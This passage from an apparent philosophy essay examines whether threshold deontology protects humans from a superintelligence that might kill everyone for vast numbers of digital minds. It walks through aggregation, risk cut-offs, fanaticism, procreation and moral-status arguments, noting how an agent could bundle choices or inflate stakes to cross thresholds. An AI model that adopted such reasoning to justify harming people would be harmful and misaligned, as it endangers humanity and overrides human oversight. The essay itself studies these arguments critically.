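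A view can avoid this result by comparing claims only with those on the other side. The fingers then still count against the hands, and the first group wins by 500 to 280. But suppose that, on this view, you should spare 150 fingers rather than save 13 hands and, in a separate choice, save two people from death rather than one. Now suppose a single choice settles both matters, so you can help either the fingers group and the two people or the hands group and the one person. The one person facing death makes the fingers on the other side irrelevant. The two lives count for 200, while the hands and the one life count for 360, so you should now help the people you would have turned away in each separate choice.

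Hart argues that this is neither fatal nor a dilemma, and someone might accept a few strange verdicts to save Jones. Such verdicts would be harder to accept from an agent that made decisions for billions of people, because it could often choose whether to treat two decisions as one, and so decide whose claims counted.

Even if limited aggregation survives these objections, it does little to protect humans from a superintelligence. Suppose 10²⁵ digital minds already exist and will all lose power for good unless the superintelligence kills everyone on Earth. If these minds are conscious and want to go on living, each stands to lose a whole life. Their claims are comparable to ours, so they all count, and they outnumber us by more than a thousand trillion to one.

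Limited aggregation forbids killing people to give digital minds a slightly more pleasant afternoon, however many minds would benefit. But a superintelligence could get around this by concentrating the benefits, using the same computing power to keep a smaller number of minds alive instead of making a vast number slightly happier.

The view might even count against humans. A digital mind might expect to live another 10,000 years, while a human might have 40 left. If a claim had to be at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor to count, and strength depended on years of life, human claims would not count at all. Voorhoeve's reasoning gives a better answer. A person may surely put her own 40 years ahead of a stranger's 10,000, so her claim would be relevant, though a large number of other claims could still outweigh it.

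A deontologist could refuse to add up losses across individuals, so that humans could not be outweighed by a larger number of future minds. In 1977 John Taurek argued that the numbers should not count. One reason for this view is that nobody suffers the combined loss of several people. If two people each lose an arm, no one loses two. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view would leave us with no reason to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, and no reason not to turn it away from one person and towards five. Few deontologists accept these implications.

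### Small chances of large benefits

Greaves and MacAskill themselves suggested another way limited aggregation might bear on the far future. Most efforts to improve the far future are unlikely to succeed, so although the possible beneficiaries are enormous in number, each gets only a very small chance of a large benefit. If that chance counts as only a small benefit, perhaps these people's claims are as irrelevant as the football viewers'.

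Mogensen thinks nobody should take seriously the view that many people's small chances of being saved can't add up to outweigh one person's much stronger claim. On that view, we should save one patient who is dying of a disease rather than vaccinate the whole population against it, even if the vaccine would save millions. The vaccine is unlikely to save any particular person's life, so each person would have only a trivial claim.

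He is surely right about the vaccine, but a gamble on the far future may be different. Suppose the vaccine reduces the risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of a billion people. It will almost certainly save about 10,000 lives, though we don't know whose. If a superintelligence kills everyone on Earth for a one-in-ten-billion chance of a vast future, it will almost certainly save nobody. We can't distinguish a likely benefit to some unknown people from an unlikely benefit to everyone by looking at one person's chances at a time, because we also need to know how likely the whole benefit is.

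There are at least two ways to build this into a threshold. Take the ratio rule, B ≥ kH, with k set at 1,000. The first way is to use expected benefits and harms, so that the agent multiplies each possible benefit by its probability, adds up the results, and checks whether the total is at least 1,000 times the expected harm. The second is to require a high enough probability, say 95 per cent, that the actual benefit will be at least 1,000 times the harm. The two rules disagree about all three of these plans:

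| Plan | Expected lives saved per person killed | Probability of meeting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one person for a 96% chance of saving 1,000 | 960: forbidden | 96%: permitted |
| Kill one person for a 94% chance of saving a million | 940,000: permitted | 94%: forbidden |
| Kill eight billion people for a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of securing 10²³ lives | 1,250: permitted | 10⁻¹⁰: forbidden |

In the last plan, the expected benefit is 10²³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or 10¹³ lives. That is 1,250 for each human killed, so the first rule permits the plan even though its chance of success is only one in ten billion. The second rule forbids it, and would still forbid it if the possible future were a trillion times larger. Nagel thought the case for breaking a restriction had to be extremely certain as well as extremely weighty, and the second rule is much closer to his view.

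But the second rule gives the wrong result for the first two plans. If killing one person is permissible for a 96 per cent chance of saving 1,000, it should be permissible for a 94 per cent chance of saving a million. Lowering the required probability to 50 per cent would fix this pair of cases but create a similar problem around 50 per cent.

An agent with many gambles could also exploit the second rule. Suppose that killing one person gives a 50 per cent chance of saving 3,000, and that the superintelligence has 100 independent opportunities to do this. The rule forbids each killing on its own, since 50 per cent is less than 95 per cent. If the superintelligence treats all 100 as a single plan, it must save at least 100,000 people, so at least 34 of the gambles have to succeed. The probability of that is more than 99.9 per cent, so the rule permits the plan.

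Neither rule protects humans from a superintelligence that can be confident of success. If it had a 99 per cent chance of securing 10²³ lives, both rules would let it kill everyone.

### When the agent might not be killing anyone innocent

In the plans above, the killing is certain and only the benefit is in doubt, but people are often unsure whether an act would break a constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. A deontologist who put avoiding any such risk ahead of everything else could never drive, and perhaps could do nothing at all.

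The obvious solution is to allow an act only if the probability that it kills an innocent person is below a cut-off of, say, 10 per cent. Any exact figure will seem arbitrary, just as a threshold of 1,000 lives does. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a further problem in 2006. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may shoot a skier who means to kill, but not one who doesn't know he will cause an avalanche, and you can't tell which kind either of them is.

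Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance that each skier is innocent, and that these chances are independent. The risk for each shot is below the cut-off, so each shot is permissible on its own. But the probability that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, so you may not shoot both. If you reply that we should judge each shot separately, Jackson and Smith ask what happens if you have only one bullet and can hit both skiers with it. Your reply would then imply that you may kill them with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe.

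Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that deontologists should apply the cut-off to each potential victim separately, because rights belong to individuals and the two skiers combined are not an individual. Each skier faces only an 8 per cent risk of wrongful death, so on this view you may shoot both, however many bullets it takes.

This handles the skiers well, but the same problem can return when an agent repeatedly puts one person at risk. Michael Huemer added that, on this view, it would be better to expose many people to a risk just below the cut-off than one person to a risk just above it. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, you could expose 100 people to a 9 per cent risk of death, which would kill about nine of them, but you could not expose one person to an 11 per cent risk.

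Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017) gives an even more extreme example. You want to drive to a shop for new running shoes, but city officials tell you that driving now will release a virus from your car. The virus will spread around the world until it finds and kills the one person who is not immune at that moment. Each person's chance of being the victim is about one in seven billion, which is lower than the risks we impose on others every day. But someone is almost certain to die, and you obviously may not make the drive.

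A superintelligence could spread harm in the same way. If it chose 8,000 of the eight billion humans at random and killed them, each person's risk beforehand would be only one in a million. A cut-off for each individual's risk would allow this unless it were so low that it also forbade much ordinary driving.

### Tenenbaum's alternative

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists should not multiply probabilities by values at all. Multiplying them makes sense for someone trying to bring about as much of something as possible, but a deontologist who refuses to lie or kill is not trying to maximize anything. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, a 30 per cent chance of having lied is not necessarily 30 per cent as disrespectful as lying.

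On his account, constraints apply to kinds of intentional act, and the level of risk affects which kind of act someone is performing. Killing a person, endangering someone's life and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds of act, each with its own rule. For example, one may endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, but one may impose trivial risks for small goods.

Which rule applies depends on more than the probability of harm. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than someone he fired at from ten metres away. Yet only the shooting counts as endangering someone.

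What the agent knows also matters. If you may kill only culpable attackers, you have to know that a skier is one before you shoot him. You may shoot both skiers if you know this about both, and neither if you know it about neither. This rule doesn't use probabilities, so they can't add up and create a problem.

Tenenbaum allows that it may be harder to know something when more depends on it. In one example, he charges children to pet a llama that he knows doesn't spit. A friend then tells him that one child is so allergic to llama saliva that contact with it would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. His evidence about the llama hasn't changed, but it no longer seems right to say he knows it won't spit.

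A threshold deontologist could adapt this by holding that a constraint gives way only when the agent knows that breaking it will prevent a catastrophe. A superintelligence that killed all eight billion people for a one-in-ten-billion chance of a better future would not know this. If the standard for knowledge rises with the stakes, the superintelligence would need extraordinary evidence that its plan would work before it could permissibly kill so many.

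Repeated acts are a problem for this account too. A soldier may know each time he fires that his target is a culpable attacker, and also know that in a long enough war he will eventually make a mistake. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, someone takes a dog to work in a large office building, where one unknown colleague has a dangerous allergy. The colleague would be harmed only if the lift broke down with both the colleague and the dog inside, which is so unlikely that bringing the dog seems fine. But then the dog's owner becomes the lift operator. Each journey is as safe as before, but the risk adds up over a year.

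Tenenbaum accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each one is permissible. Committing oneself to the whole series is a further act that we can judge separately, and sometimes it is an act of a very different kind. For example, setting up a system of criminal courts is not the same as convicting an innocent person, although the courts will sometimes do that. But driving with the virus in the car differs in no important way from a single act that is almost certain to kill someone.

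Tenenbaum's view fits our judgements about these cases better than any cut-off does, but it is less helpful when a plan falls between two kinds of act. He thinks the boundary between endangering people and imposing a trivial risk on them is vague, and that a very small reduction in risk can't by itself make a forbidden act permissible. This seems true of most human decisions. But his account would give little guidance to a superintelligence deciding whether a plan with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone counts as endangering them.

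### Fanaticism

The expected-benefit rule permitted killing eight billion people for a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of success because the possible future was so large. Philosophers call this way of deciding fanaticism. A fanatical agent would give up any certain benefit for any chance, however small, of a large enough one. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be is fanatical in this sense.

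The uncertainty may be about morality as well as technology. Suppose a superintelligence assigns a probability of only one in 10²⁰ to simulated minds having any moral status. If it could run 10³⁸ simulated lives, Bostrom's figure for a century, the expected number of lives with moral status would still be 10¹⁸, or 125 million for each human now alive. It would therefore not be stopped from killing everyone for the sake of these lives by being almost sure that they are worth nothing.

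Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, found that the case for giving priority to the far future may depend on fanaticism, which means letting minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs decide what to do. He compared a model in which humanity spreads through space indefinitely with one in which it stays on Earth and stops growing, and allowed for uncertainty about which is right. Far-future projects came out well if one simply maximized expected value, but on some plausible views about the world, this was largely because of those minuscule probabilities. Wilkinson argues that rejecting such projects on principle also has troubling implications. Someone who always prefers a certain benefit to people alive today over a chance of one in 1,000 or less of benefiting future people, however many there are, has to accept some other implausible conclusion about which prospects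 are better.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that what an agent does will then depend on how we describe the possibilities. If we divide a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster into a million equally likely ways it might happen, each has only a one-in-a-billion chance, and the agent may ignore them all. The agent would also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both were below the cut-off. Ignored risks can also add up. Someone who took a million independent one-in-a-million risks of killing a person would have about a 63 per cent chance of killing at least one.

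Another approach puts an upper limit on the total value of saving lives. Some philosophers have used this to model an absolute constraint against killing that still tolerates risk. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000, then no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. But an act with up to a 10 per cent risk of killing one could still be justified if it saved enough people.

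An upper limit makes some people's lives count for almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it also makes an agent near the limit extremely cautious. Once a plan would save enough people, the agent would refuse to reduce the plan's probability of success by even one per cent, no matter how many more lives that could save.

The encyclopedia also gives a simple argument for fanaticism, adapted from the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk. Suppose ten billion people face two options. Under the first, one of them, chosen at random, will definitely receive some benefit. Under the second, there is a one-in-ten-billion chance that all of them will receive a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and would get more under the second option, so all ten billion should prefer it. Yet if we choose it, almost certainly nobody will get anything.

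But fanatical agents can make choices that look irrational. One example involves a gamble that saves two people if a coin lands heads on the first toss, four if it first lands heads on the second, eight on the third, and so on without limit. The expected number of lives saved is infinite but the actual number is always finite, so an agent that maximized expected lives saved would prefer the gamble to any of its possible results. Whatever the result, the agent would want to give it up and play again, and might even pay not to learn it.

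Both sides of this dispute face difficulties, but a threshold deontologist doesn't have to settle it before she can say whether a superintelligence may gamble with human lives. Kowalczyk's argument is about which of two prospects is better, and it works because everyone affected by the gamble it describes would choose it for their own sake. The eight billion humans in the superintelligence's gamble would not choose it, because they will die whether or not it succeeds, and any benefits will go to others. A person could therefore be fanatical about giving her own money away and still think that nobody may kill for a one-in-ten-billion chance of doing good.

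## Whether minds not yet created, or of higher status, count towards the threshold

The argument from astronomical stakes appeals to the good of every mind that a superintelligence could create or protect. But creating a mind is very different from protecting one, and a threshold deontologist may think that only protection can justify killing anyone. Three cases help to separate the possibilities, each involving the 10²⁵ digital minds that one star could power. We can assume for now that each mind is conscious and counts as much as a human.

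- The rescue case is the one that limited aggregation failed to rule out: the minds already exist and will lose power for good unless the superintelligence kills all eight billion humans.
- In the creation case, none of the minds exists yet. By killing all eight billion humans, the superintelligence could take over the Sun and use it to create them, and their lives would be happy.
- In the prevention case, an automated factory that nobody can switch off is about to create the minds, and their lives will be constant agony. The superintelligence can destroy the factory only in a way that also kills all eight billion humans.

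Janik's case, like the other standard catastrophe cases, resembles only the rescue case, because the people at risk already exist. Anyone between Washington and Boston could demand to know why he would let the bomb go off. In the creation case, if the superintelligence leaves humans alone, the minds it could have created never exist, so none of them can demand an explanation. The minds at stake in the prevention case don't exist yet either, but if the superintelligence does nothing, 10²⁵ minds will soon have good reason to wish it had acted.

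We need to ask whether the beneficiaries will exist whatever the agent does, as well as whether they exist yet. Suppose Janik's bomb will go off in 150 years. Everyone it will kill is unborn, but people will be living in those cities whatever he does, and their deaths will be as bad as anyone's. The minds in the creation case, by contrast, are only possible people.

### The non-identity problem

Most large changes to the future change who lives in it. People meet different partners and conceive children at different times, and after a few generations the whole population is made up of different people. This creates what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. An act can lead to worse lives than an alternative would have, without being worse for anyone, because the people who live those lives would otherwise not have existed.

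Mogensen illustrated the problem with a woman called Hiroko, who has an infection that will cause any child she conceives now to be blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and she will have a different child, who can see. Assuming that blindness makes a life go less well, many people think Hiroko ought to wait. But if she doesn't, her blind child can hardly complain, since he would never have existed if she had waited.

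Mogensen agreed that it would be better for Hiroko to wait but argued that she may have no duty to do so. She would be free to have a blind child if the only alternative were no child, and free to have no child if the only alternative were a sighted child. Mogensen asked why she should not then be free to have a blind child rather than a sighted one.

He admitted that permissions do not always combine in this way. You may miss lunch with a friend to save a life at great risk to yourself, and you may play video games all afternoon rather than take that risk, but you may not miss the lunch to play video games. He claimed only that anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait has to explain what goes wrong in her case, and he rejected several explanations. One, from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, is that conceiving now harms the child when Hiroko could provide similar benefits without the harm. He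 replied that a doctor who can save only one of two patients need not choose the one who would recover without pain. This reply is not decisive, because it may be fair to ignore a painful recovery when two lives are at stake and both patients already have a claim to the doctor's help, whereas neither of Hiroko's possible children has such a claim.

He also suspected that our reaction depends on a dubious idea of what is normal. Few people would tell Hiroko to wait a year so that her child could have extraordinarily sharp senses instead of ordinary ones. Most improvements to the far future are like this, because they would replace people whose lives would be good with people whose lives would be even better.

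Hiroko's choice concerns one child, but Mogensen argued that she seems to have no duty to wait even when far more is at stake. Suppose she faces the same choice again and again. If she may conceive without waiting once, she may presumably do so every time, and may even resolve in advance to do so. The difference in value between always waiting and never waiting grows with each repetition and can be as large as we like, yet she never seems to acquire a duty. The case of the village saved by killing one outsider after another is a reason to be cautious about this kind of reasoning, but there the number of victims grew while the number of people saved stayed the same. Hiroko has no victims, so her series is easier to accept.

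If this is right, the superintelligence may have no duty to create happy minds, however many it could create. It might still be permitted to kill for their sake, and Mogensen's explanation of Hiroko's freedom leaves this open. He drew on the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between two kinds of strength a reason can have. A reason has requiring strength if it can make acting otherwise wrong, and justifying strength if it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. The chance to save a life at great personal risk has enough justifying strength to make it permissible to miss a lunch appointment, but not enough requiring strength to make it wrong to keep playing video games.

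Mogensen proposed that the fact that an act would create a happy life has no requiring strength, but has justifying strength in proportion to how good the life would be. This explains why a couple may have a child even if doing so burdens their other children or the environment, and why nobody has to have one. The view also leaves humans unprotected in the creation case.

### The procreation asymmetry

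Many philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have strong reason not to create miserable lives but little or no reason to create happy ones. Jan Narveson, an early defender of the view in the 1960s and 1970s, said that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

Narveson thought that duties are owed to people. On his view, a couple who have a child whose life contains nothing but suffering have failed that child, but a couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy have failed nobody. This fits well with the idea that thresholds come from respect, since an agent that creates nobody has left nobody out of its deliberations. But if only victims matter, it is hard to see why it would even be better for Hiroko to wait, because her blind child is glad to be alive.

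Johann Frick's defence depends less on victims. He compares our reasons to make people's lives go well with our reasons to keep promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. You also have a reason not to make a promise you know you will break. Similarly, if you create someone, you have a reason to make their life go well. This gives you no reason to create anyone, but it does give you a reason not to create someone whose life is bound to go badly.

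Frick's comparison impressively explains both halves of the asymmetry with a single idea. But happiness does not seem to matter in quite the way that kept promises do. An old woman may be glad to have lived a good life, and grateful to her parents for it, but it would be odd to be glad merely that the world contains one more kept promise.

Chappell sees no reason in principle why we could not create a happy person for that person's own sake. When we avoid creating a miserable life, he says, we can do so for the sake of the possible person who would have suffered, even though that person never exists. This is a good answer to anyone who says that a merely possible person cannot give us reasons. Narveson could still reply that what matters is whether failing to act on the reason would leave a victim, which happens when a couple create a miserable child but not when they decline to create a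 happy one.

A further objection is that giving no weight to happy lives makes it hard to justify having a future at all. Mogensen raised this against a view that the philosopher Jeff McMahan considered in 2013 and eventually rejected. On that view, the good in a possible person's life can cancel out the bad in the same life, but it gives us no reason to create that person. If humanity continues, a few children will be born with terrible genetic diseases and suffer without relief all their lives. Since the view doesn't let other people's happiness cancel that suffering, we would apparently have to end the human race, or at least make it much smaller. Mogensen avoids this by allowing happy lives to justify the creation of miserable ones.

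The difference has a large effect on the creation case. Suppose unavoidable errors make one in every million of the new minds miserable, resulting in 10¹⁹ miserable lives. If happy lives count for nothing against them, the superintelligence ought not to create the minds, even if doing so would harm no humans. If happy lives can justify so much misery, it is harder to explain why they could never justify killing eight billion people.

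Making new lives count for less will not protect humans, even if a threshold deontologist says that killing is much harder to justify than creating a miserable life. Suppose that creating a happy life counts a millionth as much towards the threshold as saving a life. Creating 10²⁵ minds would then count as much as saving 10¹⁹ lives. If the threshold is 1,000 lives saved for each person killed, that is more than a million times what is needed to justify killing all eight billion humans. To avoid this result, she has to say that creating happy lives does not count towards the threshold at all, or that its total contribution has a limit.

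There is some support for not counting minds that don't yet exist at all. Suppose the device inside the innocent bystander would release a cure for infertility instead of stopping a bomb, and 10,000 couples would each have a happy child as a result. Killing the bystander for this seems plainly wrong, even though the couples' own happiness is also at stake. Many people who find this obvious would let Janik kill the bystander to save 10,000 people who are already alive.

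The case is less clear if everyone in the world has become infertile and the cure would let humanity continue. Some people who would protect the bystander from the 10,000 couples may feel that too much is now at stake. They may think that the lives of future generations count after all, or they may be thinking of the people already alive, who would grow old in an emptying world and see their life's work come to nothing. A deontologist who doesn't count the creation of happy lives towards the threshold can still count those losses. But in the creation case, the humans who would suffer from humanity's extinction are the ones the superintelligence would kill.

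The procreation asymmetry does not protect humans in the prevention case. Anyone who uses it to dismiss the creation of happy minds also accepts that miserable lives matter, and here there would be 10²⁵ of them. If the superintelligence spared humanity, it would only be allowing this misery, since it would not be creating the minds itself. But thresholds are supposed to apply in such cases, just as they do to Janik, who would only be allowing deaths if he spared the bystander. If each life of agony is at least as bad as a death, destroying the factory would exceed a threshold of 1,000 to one by a factor of more than a trillion.

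Even without a factory, a human civilization that spread through space would contain some miserable lives. An AI system that cared only about preventing misery might therefore regard ordinary human reproduction as a catastrophe.

### Emergencies and opportunities

People who would protect the bystander from the 10,000 couples may think that only averting a disaster can justify killing. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, discussed a distinction of this kind when writing about people who might use biotechnology or computers to improve their minds so much that they became "post-persons", with a higher moral status than ours. He took from McMahan the idea of a supreme emergency, in which sacrificing someone is necessary to prevent a very large number of deaths. For instance, it may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop its reactor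 from destroying a town.

Agar contrasted these emergencies with supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone is the best way to secure a great benefit. He concluded that "supreme opportunities involving only persons seem not to permit the sacrifice of persons". He gave the example of medical research, where we strictly limit what scientists may do to human subjects even if we believe looser rules would bring great benefits.

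Medical research is an awkward example, because curing a disease that kills a million people a year would prevent those deaths. The disease is surely an emergency for the patients. Our refusal to let scientists kill their subjects may have more to do with using people as means, or with how uncertain research is, than with a difference between preventing harm and providing benefits.

It can also be hard to say whether an agent is responding to an emergency or pursuing an opportunity. Suppose that some digital minds will run for only 100 years unless a superintelligence kills humans to get more energy, in which case they will run for 10,000. The superintelligence could describe this either as an opportunity to give them much longer lives or as an emergency in which they are about to die 9,900 years early. The creation case is easier to classify because a mind that never exists loses nothing,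 so failing to create it can only be a missed opportunity. On Agar's distinction, the rescue and prevention cases would be emergencies.

But Agar did not think humans could rely on this protection if beings of higher status existed. He offered two explanations of why we may not sacrifice a person to benefit others. One is that people are capable of practical reason, which would still be true after post-persons arrived. The other is that people have the highest status of those involved. If the second is right, creating post-persons would demote us, and they might be permitted to sacrifice us for their benefit as well as in emergencies. He favoured the second because we already accept sacrificing things of lower status for those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases.

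The carrots do little to support Agar's case, since a carrot has no interests to sacrifice. The monkey experiments are better evidence, but only if they are morally acceptable. *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (Douglas 2012) makes a related criticism. Agar assumed that post-persons would always treat ordinary people as morality requires, yet he based his prediction of how we would fare on how monkeys fare among humans, who often mistreat animals. The relevant comparison is with a world in which humans treat animals only in justified ways, and we don't know how well monkeys would fare there.

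### Minds that gain more and minds that count for more

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways digital minds could have a stronger claim than humans. They call a mind a super-beneficiary if it gets far more wellbeing than a human does from the same resources. For example, it might run on very little energy, or think so fast that it fits centuries of experience into a year. They call a mind a super-patient if it has a higher moral status than humans, so that its interests count for more even when they are no greater than ours.

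Super-beneficiaries would often take priority over humans even if everyone had the same status. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) defend the view that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. On this view, they explain, we should still save a drowning person rather than a drowning mouse, because a person's life usually contains more of value. By the same reasoning, a digital mind with a much richer or longer life ahead of it might take priority over a human.

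Lifespan matters a great deal if the threshold measures harm by how much good life someone loses. Suppose that a human has 40 years left and a digital mind could have 40,000 equally good years. At a threshold of 1,000 to one, saving that one mind would justify killing the human.

Measuring harm by the time people lose has terrible results even among humans. A man with one week to live would lose only a week if someone killed him, while a young woman with 60 years ahead of her has more than 3,000 weeks to lose. By the same calculation, one could kill him to save her. This measure made it easier to permit Wonnell's atomic bomb, whose victims would soon have died anyway, but a deontologist cannot accept it as a general rule. She could instead count each killing as equally serious, however much life the victim has left. A single super-beneficiary would then no longer meet the threshold, though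 a large number of them still could.

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan rejects the view that everyone who counts morally has the same status. He argues that the features that make someone matter, such as the capacity to feel and to act on one's own goals, come in degrees. Without some special explanation, we should expect those who have more of these features to count for more. On his view, people count for more than animals, and some animals count for more than others. He insists that this does not excuse the way humans treat animals, which he calls a moral horror.

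Kagan also thinks that hierarchy affects constraints. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, summarizes the argument with the case of a castaway who will starve unless he kills an animal, such as a deer or a fish. Most people think he may kill it. But if a fish has the same status as a human, killing it has to meet the same threshold as killing a person, and saving one life falls far short of that threshold. A hierarchical view solves the problem because the fish's right not to be killed is weaker and so easier to override.

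We can add status to the ratio rule by requiring that

B × s₁ ≥ k × H × s₂,

where s₁ is the status of each beneficiary and s₂ is the status of each victim. Count each death as one unit, give humans a status of one, and keep k at 1,000. If a fish has a status of one ten-thousandth, the right-hand side is only a tenth, so the castaway may kill the fish to save his own life. Now suppose that a digital mind has a status of 1,000. Saving just one such mind would justify killing a human, but killing one would require saving a million humans. The numbers are invented, and Kagan does not commit himself to a particular formula, but any rule of this general kind will make humans easier to sacrifice as the status of others rises.

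Agar reports a similar suggestion by McMahan. Saving enough innocent people may justify killing one innocent person, but it might still be wrong to kill a being of higher status to save the same number. On this view, people are highly but not absolutely inviolable, and other beings could be more inviolable than people.

Kagan calls the possibility of beings superior to us humbling but not unacceptable. He adds that they would still have strong duties towards us. Brouwer and van der Deijl are convinced by his answer to the worry that such beings could enslave us. For a threshold deontologist, however, the strength of those duties depends on how many minds must be at stake before one may kill a human. If saving a single mind is enough, the human does not have much of a right to life.

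Kagan's view also seems to imply that some people count for slightly more than others, since people's mental capacities differ. To avoid this, he proposes a small number of levels, perhaps five or six, with all ordinary adults on the same one. He does so mainly because humans could not cope with tracking every small difference. But a superintelligence might have no trouble tracking them, so it would need some other reason to treat all humans as equals.

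### Whether a mind can be replaced

Many digital minds might have a lower status than ours rather than a higher one. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, describes "unconnected individuals", which can feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires or plans. He thinks their suffering matters but that they are replaceable, so nothing would be lost if one ceased to exist and an exactly similar one began to exist at the same moment. Killing an unconnected individual is therefore much like preventing one from coming into existence.

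McMahan had simple animals in mind, but someone could presumably build a digital mind of this kind. If the 10²⁵ minds in the rescue case were unconnected, saving them would be no more important than creating them, and a deontologist who gave no weight to creating happy lives could refuse to kill anyone for their sake. This would limit what a superintelligence could achieve by filling computers with simple pleasures. The argument would not apply to minds that remembered their past and planned for their future.

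Such a view would still not affect the prevention case, because an unconnected individual's pain is bad even if the individual is replaceable. McMahan thinks such an individual's suffering gives us a weaker reason to act than a person's equally bad suffering, since a person also matters for her own sake. In one of his illustrations, a person's status doubles the strength of the reason to prevent her suffering. Halving the weight of each mind's suffering makes no practical difference when there are more than a thousand trillion minds for each human.

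Philosophers also disagree about whether a mind must be conscious to count. According to Brouwer and van der Deijl, Kagan thinks that having preferences and acting on them is enough, and that switching off HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, forever would wrong it even if it felt nothing. They object that a thermostat also has something like a goal and acts on it, yet nobody thinks it matters morally. Kagan has suggested to them that HAL's beliefs and desires are complex enough to count and a thermostat's are not, but it is unclear why complexity should matter if there is nobody there to care what happens. If Kagan is right, a superintelligence could meet a threshold by protecting minds that had no experiences.

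### Creating beings who outrank us

Agar concluded that it would be wrong to create post-persons, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we can avoid having to meet those needs by not creating such beings. This is close to a rule against creating needs that one would later have to meet by harming someone else.

Douglas replied that the lives of post-persons might be valuable enough to outweigh the harm to us. He imagined a world with all the animals that exist now but no people, and a godlike observer deciding whether to add people. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, partly because people would be permitted to sacrifice animals. But many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not at all clear that the observer should leave them out.

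The example gives some support to the idea that creating good lives can justify imposing costs on others. Someone who gave no weight to new happy lives would have to say that the observer should leave the world without people, which we might find hard to believe, although as humans we are not impartial. But the observer creates beings whose existence will leave the animals worse off, without killing any animals to make room for them. A superintelligence that created digital minds and left humans with a smaller share of the universe would be doing something similar, and a deontologist could allow this while forbidding the superintelligence to kill anyone.

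### Equal status and unequal numbers

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than humans. He holds that all persons have equal moral status, and that a person is someone who can reason about what to do and take part in practices of holding one another accountable. Some people do this better than others, but we do not think they matter more. Buchanan infers that a being who reasoned far better than any human would be an enhanced person with the same status as humans. He also points out that nobody can say what a higher status would consist in.

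Agar replied that small differences in ability might not affect status even if very large ones did. Similarly, a language school puts students with somewhat different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class but still has an advanced class. He thought we should expect to have trouble describing a higher status, because anyone who fully understood the kind of reasoning it required would already be capable of that reasoning. He argued that such a status probably exists because we already know of three levels, those of rocks, animals such as sheep, and persons, and it would be surprising if there were no higher level in the vast range of possible minds above ours.

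Three levels are little evidence, especially when one of them is having no status at all. Agar added that we should defer to sincere beings who reason much better than we do, just as we defer to mathematicians. But deferring to mathematicians about mathematics does not give them the right to sacrifice us. If a superintelligence claimed that its interests counted for a thousand times as much as ours, we would have no way of checking, and it would have an obvious motive for saying so.

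Buchanan's position therefore seems safer, but it offers humans very little protection when they are so heavily outnumbered. In the rescue case, the digital minds do not need a higher status than ours to meet a threshold of 1,000 to one. As Agar describes them, supreme emergencies already allow sacrificing some people to save many more of equal status.

Even if humans had much higher moral status than digital minds, enough digital minds would still meet the threshold. If each counted for only a billionth as much as a human, 10²⁵ of them would count for as much as 10¹⁶ humans, more than a thousand times the threshold. To fall short of it, each would have to count for less than a trillionth of a human, which is hard to believe of a mind that could think and feel as we do.

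Equal status would also restrict what anyone could do to digital minds for humans' sake. At the same ratio, saving all eight billion humans from extinction could justify killing at most eight million digital minds.

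## Whether crossing the threshold requires the harm, and whether victims may resist

Suppose the stakes in the rescue case cross the threshold, so that a superintelligence may kill all eight billion humans to keep 10²⁵ digital minds running. The killing might be required, or it might be optional, as giving a kidney to a stranger is. Either way, it might still wrong the people who die, so that the superintelligence owes them something.

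Whether a justified killing wrongs its victim depends on why it is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of justification. A man who tries to murder someone out of jealousy is liable to defensive harm, which means he has no right against it in the circumstances, so his intended victim does not wrong him by killing him. But someone who diverts the runaway trolley away from five people kills a worker on the siding who has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. Even if killing him is justified as the lesser evil, it infringes his right, and many people think it creates a duty to compensate, as breaking open the drug box did in Thomson's example.

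Humans would be in the worker's position, since they did nothing to cut off the digital minds' power. But if the superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate, and the tragic remorse that Johnson expects Janik to feel would not help the dead.

A superintelligence could compensate people for a smaller harm, such as taking half of their farmland, though the precedent from armies is discouraging. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* describes how armies sometimes offer condolence payments for civilians they have permissibly killed, but deny liability and use the payments to help defeat insurgents. A superintelligence that didn't need human goodwill would lack even that motive to pay.

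### Whether the harm is required

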